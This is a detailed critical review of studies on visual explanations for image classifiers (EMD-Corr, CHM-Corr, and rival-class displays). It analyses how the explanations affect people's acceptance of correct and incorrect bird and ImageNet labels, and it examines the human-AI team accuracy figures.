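These matching networks perform semantic correspondence, which Kim (2024), in *Efficient Semantic Matching With Hypercolumn Correlation*, defines as matching two images that show different instances of the same category. If the category is simply "bird", a good matching network should pair the head of an Elegant Tern with the head of a Caspian Tern, so a sensible match between two heads is not evidence that the birds belong to the same species. Matching methods have improved since 2022. *Semantic Correspondence* (2025), a survey of the field, presents a simple method that achieved the best results to date on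 several benchmarks, so a newer network might find better counterparts than CHM-Corr did.

### What the boxes on the screen show

Participants saw up to five training photographs from the predicted class, each paired with the query image. Coloured boxes marked the five matched patches in both images. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen explain on the project's code page, *visual correspondence XAI*, that viewers compare boxes of the same colour, such as face with face and neck with neck.

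The boxes mark the pairs of patches that the classifier used to re-rank that training photograph, so unlike a post hoc explanation, they show something that helped determine the label. Both patches come from complete photographs that the viewer can inspect, while other classifiers compare the query with prototype patches learned during training.

The boxes show only part of the classifier's decision. The classifier used whole-image features to make the shortlist, so the background may have helped a photograph get selected even if every box lies on the bird. Like the whole-image display, the box display leaves out the other classes that received votes, so a viewer who sees Caspian Terns can't tell how well the Elegant Terns matched.

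A box shows which patches are matched, but its colour doesn't show how similar they are. Both methods choose the best available pairs, which can still be poor matches. For example, the flows in EMD-Corr always add up to 1, so some flows are always the largest, even between a bird and an unrelated object. If fewer than five patches pass the threshold, the CHM-Corr demo code still draws five boxes and places the extra ones on patches it had discarded.

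The edges of a box are approximate. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, but the network computes the cell's numbers from a much wider area. A box around a beak may therefore reflect the colour of the head or the sky behind it.

The boxes can also lie outside the bird, because neither classifier receives its location and the importance weights only measure resemblance to the other image's average. If both photographs show a small bird against a large blue sky, the sky patches may score highly. Matching patches often helps a classifier ignore the background. For example, both methods correctly labelled the ibex that whole-image neighbours had labelled a parachute. In another ImageNet example from Nguyen and colleagues, EMD-Corr and the whole-image classifier both mislabelled a centipede on a red background as a lionfish, while CHM-Corr labelled it correctly.

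### Automatic patches against named body parts

Birdwatchers identify species by particular body parts, so it would be natural to make the classifier compare those parts. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with CHM-Corr+, a version of CHM-Corr that uses the patches containing the beak, tail, right wing, right foot and a fifth part, which they identify as the neck in one place in the paper and the belly in another. The locations of these parts come from annotations supplied with CUB-200. As before, the matching network finds each patch's counterpart in the other photograph, and the classifier adds up the similarities between the paired patches.

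| Patches compared | Accuracy on CUB-200 |
|---|---|
| Five patches chosen by CHM-Corr | 83.27% |
| Five named body parts | about 81.5% |
| Ten named body parts | 82.34% |
| Fifteen named body parts | 82.27% |

The gap between the two five-patch versions is about 100 of the 5,794 test photographs. Nguyen and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the automatically chosen patches are more important than the parts that experts defined.

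That conclusion goes too far, because the two versions differ in more than the location of the patches. CHM-Corr can use different patches for each training image and counts only the five best matches. CHM-Corr+ has to use the same parts every time, however badly they match, and has fewer than five patches when a branch or the bird's own body hides a part. A fairer test would let the classifier use the best five matches from all the visible body parts.

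Individual errors also show weaknesses in both versions. CHM-Corr+, the version with named parts, labelled a White-necked Raven as a Common Raven because none of its patches captured the white feathers on the neck. It also confused two hummingbirds when poorly placed part locations led it to compare mostly background. But it correctly identified a Pelagic Cormorant, while CHM-Corr missed the bird's face and chose the wrong species. A fixed list of parts works badly for birds because the distinguishing feature varies from one pair of species to the next.

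### Accuracy on birds and on unusual images

On ordinary bird photographs, neither patch-matching classifier was more accurate than the simpler methods. The table gives the percentage of correct labels that Nguyen and colleagues report for each of the four methods. All four use features from a ResNet-50 network.

| Test images | Plain network | Whole-image neighbours | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
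| CUB-200, features trained on wildlife | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |
| CUB-200, features trained on ImageNet | not tested | 54.72 | 60.29 | 53.65 |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| Artworks and cartoons | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| Images altered to fool classifiers | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Photographs with a "toaster" sticker | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |

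The wildlife features in the first row come from a network trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. These features already separate bird species well, so patch matching can add little. CHM-Corr was the least accurate of the four in that row, although the people who saw its display judged bird labels most accurately.

With the weaker ImageNet features, EMD-Corr was 5.6 points more accurate on the bird photographs than whole-image neighbours, while CHM-Corr was about a point less accurate than whole-image neighbours. Patch matching can therefore make up for features poorly suited to birds, but only EMD-Corr did so.

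The last four rows give results for images unlike the ones the network learned from. The sticker is a small round pattern designed to make ResNet-50 label any photograph as a toaster. Both classifiers beat the plain network on all four sets, by 1.3 to 4.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers comparing a few relevant patches. They show a photograph of a hen with a sticker, which EMD-Corr labelled correctly by matching the hen's head and neck.

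The table supports this explanation better for some sets than for others. On artworks, whole-image neighbours were no better than the plain network, so EMD-Corr's gain of 1.6 points comes from the patches. With the stickers, whole-image neighbours alone account for 4.26 points of EMD-Corr's 4.39-point gain, so most of the gain comes from consulting training images and very little from the patches.

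Smaller tests on 5,000 images each also suggest that the advantage is limited. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, EMD-Corr scored 36.56% and the plain network 36.54%. On slightly blurred photographs, EMD-Corr scored 65.68% and the plain network 66.12%. None of the unusual sets consists of birds, so there is no direct evidence that patch matching helps with drawings or badly lit photographs of terns.

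### Running times

Patch matching is much slower than the other methods. Nguyen and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 query images. They ran the fast neighbour search on an ordinary processor and everything else on a single graphics processor.

| Seconds per 1,000 images | CUB-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Whole-image neighbours, fast search | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| EMD-Corr, re-ranking only | 1,928 | 2,219 |
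| CHM-Corr, re-ranking only | 6,921 | 10,643 |

For every query image, EMD-Corr solves 50 transport problems, and CHM-Corr runs its matching network on 50 pairs of images. That network has about twice as many layers as the one that classifies the images. A single bird photograph takes about 2 seconds with EMD-Corr and 7 seconds with CHM-Corr, which may be acceptable when a person is going to study the result. Labelling the whole CUB-200 test set would take about 3 hours with EMD-Corr and about 11 with CHM-Corr, compared with less than a minute for the plain network.

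## Bird species with whole-image neighbours and with matched patches

In the 2022 bird experiment, people who saw whole-image neighbours rejected 33% of the AI's wrong labels, compared with 41% for people who saw no neighbours. The drop was similar in the dog experiment. People who saw CHM-Corr's matched patches rejected 53% of the wrong labels, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

These three groups judged labels from three different classifiers, so the labels as well as the displays may have caused the differences. Two other groups saw the patch-matching classifiers' training photographs without the boxes, which makes it possible to measure the effect of the boxes.

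### Six displays from four classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 355 people in the bird experiment each used one of six displays:

| Display | Classifier behind the label | Shown with the label and confidence score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | Plain ResNet-50 | Nothing | 60 |
| Whole-image neighbours | k-nearest-neighbour | Up to five training photographs of the predicted species | 59 |
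| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | EMD-Corr | Up to five re-ranked photographs, with five matched patches in each | 58 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | EMD-Corr | The same photographs without boxes | 59 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | CHM-Corr | Up to five re-ranked photographs, with five matched patches in each | 59 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | CHM-Corr | The same photographs without boxes | 60 |

All six groups also saw six representative photographs of the predicted species.

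The researchers drew each classifier's 300 right and 300 wrong labels at random from the whole CUB-200 test set. Unlike in the dog experiment, they did not filter the photographs or sort them by confidence, so the wrong labels are a fair sample of each classifier's ordinary mistakes.

After five training examples, each person answered five screening questions on hand-picked photographs. Three labels were right and two were wrong, so anyone who accepted every label failed. People who answered any question wrong left the experiment without pay. The others judged 30 photographs, half of them with wrong labels. On average, almost three people judged each photograph with each display.

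### What whole-image neighbours did

The table combines the average accuracies from *Visual correspondence-based explanations* with the more detailed rates in its appendix. All figures are percentages.

| Display | Accuracy | Correct rejection rate | Correct acceptance rate | Share of all labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 65.50 | 41.22 | 89.78 | 25.72 |
| Whole-image neighbours | 64.75 | 33.22 | 96.27 | 18.47 |
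| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 67.64 | 50.34 | 84.94 | 32.70 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 64.12 | 35.37 | 92.88 | 21.24 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 69.72 | 53.45 | 85.99 | 33.73 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 65.72 | 38.78 | 92.67 | 23.06 |

People in every group were too trusting. Half the labels were wrong, yet no group rejected more than about a third of them all.

Whole-image neighbours barely changed accuracy, because people who saw them accepted 6.5 percentage points more of the right labels but also 8 points more of the wrong ones. Thirteen people in this group accepted "Caspian Tern" for an Elegant Tern, the confusion in the example at the start, and 21 accepted "Western Gull" for a California Gull.

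The patch displays gave the highest accuracies. Nguyen and colleagues write that EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr users each did significantly better than all four groups without boxes, which would be eight significant differences, but their chart marks only six. The published averages and spreads suggest that the missing two are EMD-Corr users' leads of 2.1 points over people without neighbours and 1.9 points over people who saw CHM-Corr's photographs with the boxes hidden. With about 60 people in a group, chance could easily produce gaps of that size. CHM-Corr's lead of 4.2 points over no neighbours is less likely to be due to chance.

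### The confidence scores differed too

The plain network gave 39% of its wrong labels a confidence of 75% or more. The other classifiers rarely did this, because their confidence is a share of 20 votes and a wrong label seldom gets 15 of them. People tend to trust a high score, so the group without neighbours had the harder task.

The appendix divides the answers by the confidence on the screen, which allows a rough correction. The table covers wrong labels only.

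| Confidence on the screen | No neighbours: share of wrong labels | Rejected | Whole-image neighbours: share of wrong labels | Rejected | CHM-Corr with boxes: share of wrong labels | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 9% | 75.0% | 16% | 52.0% | 19% | 76.7% |
| 35% to 75% | 52% | 48.9% | 76% | 31.7% | 75% | 50.9% |
| 75% or more | 39% | 23.7% | 8% | 12.7% | 6% | 16.2% |

Within each confidence band, people without neighbours rejected a similar or larger share of wrong labels than people who saw CHM-Corr's boxes. If their wrong labels had had the same mix of confidence scores as CHM-Corr's, and they had still rejected the same proportion in each band, they would have rejected about 52% of wrong labels, almost the same as CHM-Corr users. The same correction lowers their acceptance of right labels from 90% to about 82%, below CHM-Corr users' 86%, though that estimate relies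 heavily on only 83 answers.

Whole-image neighbours look worse after the correction. With that classifier's mix of scores, people without neighbours would have rejected about 51% of wrong labels, 18 points more than the people who saw the neighbours did.

This calculation assumes that mistakes with the same score are equally easy to spot, which may be untrue because the photographs differ. But it is a good reason not to attribute the whole 12-point difference between CHM-Corr and no neighbours to the boxes.

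### The same photographs with the boxes hidden

For each patch-matching classifier, one group saw the boxes and another saw the same training photographs without them. The labels and the method of computing confidence were also the same, making this the best-controlled comparison in the experiment.

The effect on right and wrong labels follows from two published averages. Let A be a group's accuracy and R the share of all labels that it rejected, both in percent. Because half the labels were wrong,

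A = (correct rejection rate + correct acceptance rate) / 2

R = (correct rejection rate + 100 − correct acceptance rate) / 2

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

correct rejection rate = A + R − 50

correct acceptance rate = A − R + 50

For CHM-Corr, the correct rejection rate is 65.72 + 23.06 − 50 = 38.78% with the boxes hidden and 69.72 + 33.73 − 50 = 53.45% with them shown. The correct acceptance rate falls from 92.66% to 85.99% when the boxes are shown. These figures are calculated from the averages and match the rates in the appendix's chart to within rounding. The same calculation gives 89.78% for right labels without neighbours, so the 89.87% in the paper's main text appears to be a slip.

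| Effect of showing the boxes, in points | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | +15.0 | +14.7 |
| Right labels accepted | −7.9 | −6.7 |
| Accuracy with half the labels wrong | +3.5 | +4.0 |

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr match patches in quite different ways but produced almost the same result, which makes a fluke less likely. A rough 95% interval for the gain in accuracy is about 1 to 6 points for EMD-Corr and about 1 to 7 points for CHM-Corr. The boxes clearly made people reject more labels, both correct and incorrect, so people did not necessarily become better at telling the two apart.

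The boxes made people less likely to accept correct labels, mainly when the classifier was less confident. When CHM-Corr was right with a confidence between 35% and 75%, people accepted 89% of its labels without boxes and 78% with them. For EMD-Corr, acceptance fell from 92% to 73%. Above that confidence range, the boxes lowered acceptance by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

In ordinary use, CHM-Corr labels about 833 of every 1,000 bird photographs correctly. At the measured rates, showing the boxes would help people catch about 25 more of the 167 mistakes but also lead them to reject about 56 more correct labels. The boxes would be worth showing if a missed mistake did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

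For the species that people confused most, the boxes made little difference. The appendix lists the five pairs that most often caught people out with CHM-Corr, and they are the same five with and without boxes:

| True species | AI's label | People who accepted it, boxes hidden | People who accepted it, boxes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Grey Shrike | Loggerhead Shrike | 19 | 20 |
| Horned Grebe | Eared Grebe | 9 | 15 |
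| California Gull | Western Gull | 15 | 15 |
| Louisiana Waterthrush | Northern Waterthrush | 12 | 13 |
| Le Conte's Sparrow | Nelson's Sharp-tailed Sparrow | 15 | 13 |

These counts don't show how many people saw each pair, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the display cut over-reliance from 61% to 47% overall, so most of the counts should have fallen if it worked equally well on every mistake. A box around two heads can't help much if the person doesn't know which detail of the head matters, and a box on the wrong part of the bird helps even less.

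### A Sayornis that looked like a flycatcher

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a photograph of a phoebe (Sayornis) that both the whole-image classifier and CHM-Corr mislabelled as an Olive-sided Flycatcher. All four people who saw the whole-image neighbours accepted the label, but all three who saw CHM-Corr's photographs and boxes rejected it.

The whole-image neighbours looked much like the query photograph and one another. CHM-Corr's five flycatchers were more varied, and some of its boxes lay on background or uninformative parts of the picture.

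The appendix gives seven more cases with the same split. In one, both classifiers labelled a Lazuli Bunting an Indigo Bunting, and in another they labelled a Horned Lark a Grasshopper Sparrow. Everyone shown whole-image neighbours accepted the label, and everyone shown CHM-Corr's display rejected it.

Such cases are easy to find among hundreds of photographs with two to four judges each. If people decided independently at their group's average rate, four people with whole-image neighbours would all accept a given wrong label about 20% of the time, and three people with CHM-Corr's boxes would all reject one about 15% of the time. The researchers chose these cases for their outcomes, so the cases can suggest an explanation but can't test it. The researchers don't report how people with the boxes hidden judged the Sayornis, which would show whether the photographs or the boxes changed people's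 minds.

The researchers offer two hypotheses about why the patch displays led to more rejections.

Whole-image search favours photographs that resemble the query in every respect, including pose and background. Ranking by five patches lets the rest of the picture vary. More varied photographs of flycatchers might give people more chances to notice something the query bird lacks.

To test this, the researchers compared all ten pairs among the five photographs in each display, using two measures. LPIPS uses features computed by a neural network to estimate how different two images look, so a higher score means more variety. MS-SSIM measures how similar two images are in structure at several scales, so a lower score means more variety.

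| Average over pairs of examples | Whole-image neighbours | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (higher is more varied) | 0.712 | 0.768 | 0.764 |
| MS-SSIM (lower is more varied) | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.102 |

The patch-ranked photographs are more varied on both measures, but the researchers calculated the scores only for query images that everyone shown whole-image neighbours got wrong and everyone shown CHM-Corr's display got right. They don't report scores for images where the two groups did equally well, or where whole-image neighbours worked better. If the patch-ranked photographs are just as varied for those images, variety doesn't explain the difference in accuracy.

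The groups with hidden boxes provide a better test, since the more varied photographs were the only new thing they saw. They rejected 39% of wrong labels with CHM-Corr and 35% with EMD-Corr, compared with 33% for whole-image neighbours. So the change of photographs accounts for at most 6 of the 20 points between whole-image neighbours and CHM-Corr with boxes, and for 2 of the 17 points with EMD-Corr. The boxes account for the rest. Variety might still matter in combination with the boxes, but the experiment had no group that saw boxes on whole-image neighbours, which would have settled this.

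The second hypothesis is that people lose confidence in a label when the boxes show them that the classifier matched patches of background. The researchers point to the first and fourth of the five photographs in the Sayornis display as examples. People who see only whole photographs cannot see such matches.

This fits the results better, because a loss of confidence would make people reject right labels as well as wrong ones. But the only direct evidence is a few examples. The researchers did not count the boxes that missed the bird, or check whether people rejected more labels when more boxes missed it. CUB-200 includes body-part locations, so they could have made a rough count.

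People also rejected some correct labels when the boxes missed distinctive features. CHM-Corr correctly labelled a Magnolia Warbler, but its boxes missed the stripes on the belly, and both people who saw it rejected the label. All three people who saw a correct "California Gull" label rejected it when the boxes missed the wing tips and something hid the black marks on the legs. In three other cases, the query photograph was too poor to show any distinctive feature. It isn't clear that the boxes caused these rejections, because the appendix doesn't give the answers of people who saw the same photographs without them.

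Boxes pair face with face and wing with wing, so they might also simply prompt a person to compare details that they would otherwise skip. Neither hypothesis covers this possibility, and the experiment can't separate it from distrust of bad matches, since both would raise the correct rejection rate.

### The boxes did not help with everyday objects

The researchers also tested the same six displays with ImageNet photographs and 354 other people. They scored the answers against ImageNet-ReaL, a revised set of labels that allows several correct answers for one photograph.

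| ImageNet display | Accuracy | Correct rejection rate | Correct acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 81.56% | 70.28% | 92.06% |
| Whole-image neighbours | 75.76% | 56.19% | 94.53% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 78.87% | 63.14% | 93.59% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.72% | 59.80% | 94.72% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 77.23% | 59.82% | 94.65% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.56% | 58.66% | 95.98% |

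Showing the boxes raised accuracy by 1.2 points for EMD-Corr and lowered it by 0.3 points for CHM-Corr, and neither change was significant. A likely reason is that people already know how to compare everyday objects, so someone who has seen many tow trucks doesn't need a box to find the crane. People new to birds may not know which parts to compare.

People did best when they saw no neighbours. In one case, the plain network and EMD-Corr both labelled a tow truck a cab. Everyone who saw no neighbours rejected the label, but three of the six people who saw photographs of cabs, with or without boxes, accepted it.

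This seems to contradict the 2021 ImageNet experiment, in which neighbours raised accuracy from 72.44% to 76.08%. Every group in that experiment judged the labels of a single network, whereas in 2022 each classifier supplied its own labels and mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this could have affected people's accuracy. The plain network's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

Overconfidence can't explain the ImageNet result, because the plain network and the whole-image classifier each assigned a confidence of 75% or more to about 17% of their wrong labels. People without neighbours rejected 55% of these confident mistakes, and people with whole-image neighbours rejected 24%. The 2021 comparison held the labels fixed, so it is the better evidence on whether neighbours help with everyday objects.

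Even the revised labels were sometimes doubtful. One classifier labelled a laptop a "notebook", all four people accepted this, and the experiment counted all four as wrong.

### People and the AI as a team

In the results so far, people judged every label. The researchers also calculated how well a team would do if the AI handled the photographs it was confident about and people judged the rest. They combined the classifiers' test results with the answers people had already given, without running a new experiment.

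The AI accepts its own label if its confidence reaches a threshold T, and otherwise a person decides. If the AI handles a share X of the photographs, then

team accuracy = X × AI accuracy on its share + (1 − X) × human accuracy on the rest

The researchers chose each threshold using 1,000 bird photographs from the test set and evaluated it on the other 4,700 or so. For CHM-Corr the threshold was 45%. The AI handled 87.04% of the photographs and was right on 89.63% of them, while people were right on 63.58% of the rest. The team's accuracy is therefore

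0.8704 × 89.63 + 0.1296 × 63.58 = 86.25%

They compare this with an AI that works alone, accepting its confident labels and rejecting the others.

| Bird photographs | AI alone | Team | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.38% | 87.45% | +0.07 |
| Whole-image neighbours | 87.40% | 86.66% | −0.74 |
| EMD-Corr | 86.88% | 86.86% | −0.02 |
| CHM-Corr | 85.48% | 86.25% | +0.77 |

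A team has complementary accuracy if it is more accurate than both the AI alone and the people alone. Nguyen and colleagues claim this for both ImageNet and birds on the project's code page. The claim is reasonable for ImageNet, where teams beat the AI by 1.3 to 2.5 points with all four classifiers. On birds, the claim depends mainly on CHM-Corr's gain of 0.77 points, and that team was still less accurate (86.25%) than the plain network alone (87.38%). In the appendix, Nguyen and colleagues themselves describe the average benefit on birds, 0.02 points, as negligible.

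People added little on the uncertain photographs because simply rejecting all the AI's labels would do fairly well. For CHM-Corr below the 45% threshold, this would be right about 59% of the time. People improved on that by only about 4 points, on an eighth of the photographs. They caught the obvious mistakes, such as the plain network's "Caspian Tern" for a Scissor-tailed Flycatcher, which all four people rejected. But only one in three rejected "Fish Crow" for an American Crow.

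The human part of the calculation is also flawed because it uses answers from the balanced test set, where wrong labels are far too common. At the plain network's threshold of 55%, for instance, 298 of the 329 human answers (91%) concerned wrong labels, but only about 61% of the labels below that threshold in the full test set are wrong. The team figures therefore depend too much on how well people reject mistakes and too little on how well they accept uncertain but correct labels. Correcting this might move a team's accuracy by only a few tenths of a point, but the changes for the plain network and EMD-Corr are smaller than that.

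The comparison with people alone has a bigger problem. The researchers set the teams' accuracies of 86% to 87% against human accuracies of 65% to 70%, but the human figures come from a test in which half the labels were wrong. The two rates for each display can be reweighted by how often its classifier is right on the full test set:

| Display | Human accuracy, half the labels wrong | Human accuracy, ordinary use | Accepting every label |
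|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 65.5% | 82.9% | 85.8% |
| Whole-image neighbours | 64.8% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 67.6% | 79.7% | 85.0% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 64.1% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 69.7% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 65.7% | 83.7% | 83.3% |

The order would be almost reversed in ordinary use. People with whole-image neighbours missed the most mistakes but would be the most accurate, because they rarely reject a right label. Their accuracy would be 87.1%, slightly higher than the 86.66% for the team that used the same classifier. People who saw the boxes would catch about half of the classifier's mistakes, but they would still be less accurate than someone who accepted every label without looking.

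## Examples from rival classes

In the displays described so far, all the similar photographs came from the class the AI predicted. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues instead propose showing the nearest training photograph from each of the five species the AI ranked most likely. Four of the five photographs are rival-class examples, meaning nearest neighbours from other classes that the AI ranked highly. People who saw this display rejected 49% of the AI's wrong labels, compared with 22% for people who saw five photographs of the predicted species. But the people who saw rival-class examples also rejected more than twice as many of the right labels.

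### What a photograph of another tern adds

For the Elegant Tern in the example at the start, the classifier's five most likely species were Caspian Tern (64%), Elegant Tern (31%), Least Tern (2%), Forster's Tern (1%) and Arctic Tern (1%). The usual display shows five Caspian Terns. Both a Caspian and an Elegant Tern would look much like them, so the query bird's resemblance to them is weak evidence that the label "Caspian Tern" is right.

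Bayes' rule shows how weak it is. For two candidate species,

odds after looking = odds before looking × P(observation if Caspian) / P(observation if Elegant)

The classifier's scores give odds of 64 to 31, or about 2.1 to 1, in favour of Caspian Tern. Suppose a lay person would find the bird similar to the five Caspian Terns 90% of the time if it was a Caspian Tern and 80% if it was an Elegant Tern. Finding it similar then raises the odds only to 64/31 × 0.9/0.8, or about 2.3 to 1.

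Now suppose the person sees one photograph of each species, and a bird looks closer to the photograph of its own species 70% of the time. If the query bird looks closer to the Elegant Tern, the odds that the label is correct fall to 2.1 × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.9 to 1, and the person should reject the label. These percentages are invented, but whenever two species look alike, a person learns little from a close match with one until they know how well the other matches.

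A photograph from the rival class can also help people find the feature that distinguishes the two classes. If all five examples are Caspian Terns, they have the same thick red bill, so people can't tell from them that the bill is worth checking. When an Elegant Tern is shown beside a Caspian Tern, people can see that the bills differ and then look at the query bird's bill.

Photographs of rival species replace four of the five photographs of the predicted species. If the predicted species is Caspian Tern, people see only one example, so they can't see how much Caspian Terns vary and may mistake a difference in light or age for a difference between species. Even when the prediction is correct, the bird being classified may look more like one of the four rivals than like the one Caspian Tern shown.

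The rival classes are most useful when one of them is the right answer. *PCNN* reports in its appendix the share of CUB-200 test photographs for which the right species is among the plain ResNet-50's top choices. The last column, calculated from those shares, covers only the photographs the network misclassified.

| Species considered | Right species included, all photographs | Right species included, wrong labels only |
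|---|---|---|
| Likeliest only | 85.9% | 0% |
| Two likeliest | 93.1% | 51% |
| Three likeliest | 95.5% | 68% |
| Five likeliest | 97.5% | 82% |
| Ten likeliest | 98.6% | 90% |

A display with examples from this network's top five classes would therefore include the right species for about four in five of the network's mistakes. A display with examples from its top class and one rival would include the right species for half of them.

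But many of the rivals shown are not serious candidates. When the researchers counted only species with a probability of at least 1%, about 2.5 remained per photograph on average. So at least half of the five photographs on a typical screen come from species the network had practically ruled out. These photographs give people little useful evidence about the label, and one of them may happen to share the query bird's pose.

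### A comparator that corrects some labels first

The people in this study did not judge the plain network's labels. Nguyen and colleagues first used the neighbours to correct some of its mistakes, with a second network that they call an image comparator. It takes two photographs and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to show the same species. The system then re-ranks the labels as follows:

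1. The plain network names its ten likeliest species and gives each a probability.
2. The system finds the training photograph of each species that is nearest to the query image.
3. The comparator scores the query image against each of the ten photographs.
4. The system multiplies each probability by the comparator's score and outputs the species with the highest product.

The slides for the talk by Nguyen and colleagues give the scores for an Elegant Tern with the same five probabilities as the bird in the example:

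| Species | Network's probability | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspian Tern | 64% | 0.33 | 21% |
| Elegant Tern | 31% | 0.99 | 31% |
| Least Tern | 2% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Forster's Tern | 1% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Arctic Tern | 1% | 0.00 | 0% |

The comparator corrects the label to Elegant Tern, so this bird was probably not one of the wrong labels in the study, although the researchers use it to illustrate both displays.

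The researchers trained the comparator on pairs of training photographs. They paired each photograph with its ten nearest neighbours from the predicted species, which is almost always the right one for training images, and with the nearest neighbour from each of the next nine species. When they took the nine mismatched pairs from random species instead, the system's accuracy fell from 88.59% to 86.55%.

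Comparing single photographs works badly without this training. When the researchers re-ranked the most likely species by similarity alone, 87.72% of the labels were right with the trained comparator, 60.20% with the cosine distance between the plain network's whole-image features, and 54.83% with the earth mover's distance between patches. The usual displays select their example photographs using features like these. Such features are good at finding birds that look like the query bird, but the closest-looking bird often belongs to the wrong species.

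Combining the comparator's scores with the network's probabilities raises accuracy on CUB-200 from 85.83% to 88.59%, which removes about 160 of the roughly 820 mistakes on the test set. The combined system takes about 65 seconds to classify 1,000 photographs, about seven times as long as the network alone but far less than CHM-Corr.

The mistakes that remain may be harder for people to spot. The comparator checks the query image against the nearest photograph from each likely species, as people do with the rival-class display, so it should already have corrected many of the mistakes that this comparison exposes. Nguyen and colleagues looked at pairs that the comparator had wrongly judged to be the same species and found that the birds often looked very similar, as with a Black Tern and a Least Tern. In about one in eight of the remaining mistakes, the right species is not among the ten candidates,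 so the display can't show it. The researchers did not test whether people find the plain network's mistakes easier to spot.

### The bird study

The test set had 300 photographs that the re-ranked classifier labelled correctly and 300 that it labelled wrongly, and each volunteer judged 30 drawn at random. Beside the query image, 33 volunteers saw five photographs of the predicted species, and 27 saw one photograph of each of the five most likely species. Both groups did the usual accept-or-reject task.

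According to the appendix, the researchers hid the classes' confidence scores to avoid biasing people. But the sample screens show the confidence of the predicted label, such as "Purple Finch with 99% confidence", so the researchers may have hidden only the rivals' scores. In that case, someone judging the tern would see an Elegant Tern and an Arctic Tern without knowing that the classifier gave one 31% and the other 1%. They would also see four rivals beside a label with 99% confidence, as if all four were real alternatives.

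| | Five photographs of the predicted species | One photograph of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 27 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Mean accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Trials with a wrong label | 525 of 990 | 404 of 810 |
| Accuracy if half the labels were wrong | 56.6% | 64.5% |

The reported gain in accuracy is 10 points, but part of it comes from a difference in the mix of labels. Wrong labels made up 53.0% of the trials with predicted-class examples and 49.9% of the trials with rival-class examples, a difference that a random draw can easily produce. The extra wrong labels lowered the predicted-class group's score, because that group did much worse on wrong labels than on right ones. Weighting right and wrong labels equally, as in the last row of the table, reduces the gain to about 8 points. The rough 95%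 interval is about 3 to 12 points, assuming that individual scores vary as much as in the published averages.

With rival-class examples, the correct rejection rate, the share of the classifier's mistakes that people caught, was 27 percentage points higher (rough 95% interval 19 to 35), a change much larger than chance would produce. The correct acceptance rate fell by 11 points (interval 5 to 17). Showing the patch boxes in the 2022 bird experiment changed both rates in the same directions, by a little over half as much. Whether catching more mistakes is worth accepting fewer correct answers depends on how often the classifier is wrong in ordinary use.

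The two sets of volunteers may have differed in ways that affected the result. All the volunteers came from the researchers' own institution, and Nguyen and colleagues don't explain how they assigned people to the displays. If one group included more people who knew about the research, those people might have been more suspicious of the labels from the start. The researchers had screened out careless participants in 2021 and 2022 but did not do so here, and only kept the answers of people who finished all 30 trials.

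The main text gives group sizes of 33 and 27 people, while the appendix gives 35 and 25. Both pairs add up to 60, but only the first fits the 990 and 810 trials at 30 per person.

Over-reliance was higher in this study than in the earlier bird experiment. People shown predicted-class examples accepted 77.7% of wrong labels, whereas people shown whole-image neighbours in the bird experiment accepted 66.8%. The harder mistakes may explain part of the increase, and the lack of screening may explain some of the rest. Nguyen and colleagues cite the bird experiment for the claim that people who see nearest neighbours accept 81.5% of wrong labels, but in the table they cite, 81.5% is the acceptance rate for all labels, right and wrong.

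### More doubt or better judgement?

People who saw the rivals accepted 65% of all labels, compared with 85% for the other group. As in the dog experiment, a change in how readily people accepted labels could explain part of the change in accuracy.

The acceptance rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.58 with predicted-class examples and 0.82 with rival-class examples. If the predicted-class group had kept its d′ but been as doubtful as the rival-class group, its accuracy with half the labels wrong would have been about 60%. Greater doubt alone could therefore explain about half of the 8-point gain. Better judgement would explain the other half, but with this many answers, chance could just barely produce the difference in d′.

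Nguyen and colleagues similarly write that the contrasting evidence leads people to doubt the AI more often, and they warn that too much doubt could harm decisions people have to make quickly. They also credit the photographs with helping people tell similar species apart, but the evidence for this is only suggestive, whereas the evidence for more doubt is strong.

The study had no group without examples, so it can't show whether rival-class examples are better than none. It also had no group that saw only one photograph of the predicted species. The display with rivals replaced four photographs of the predicted species with four of other species, and the result may be due to the removal rather than the rivals, because five similar photographs may be more persuasive than one.

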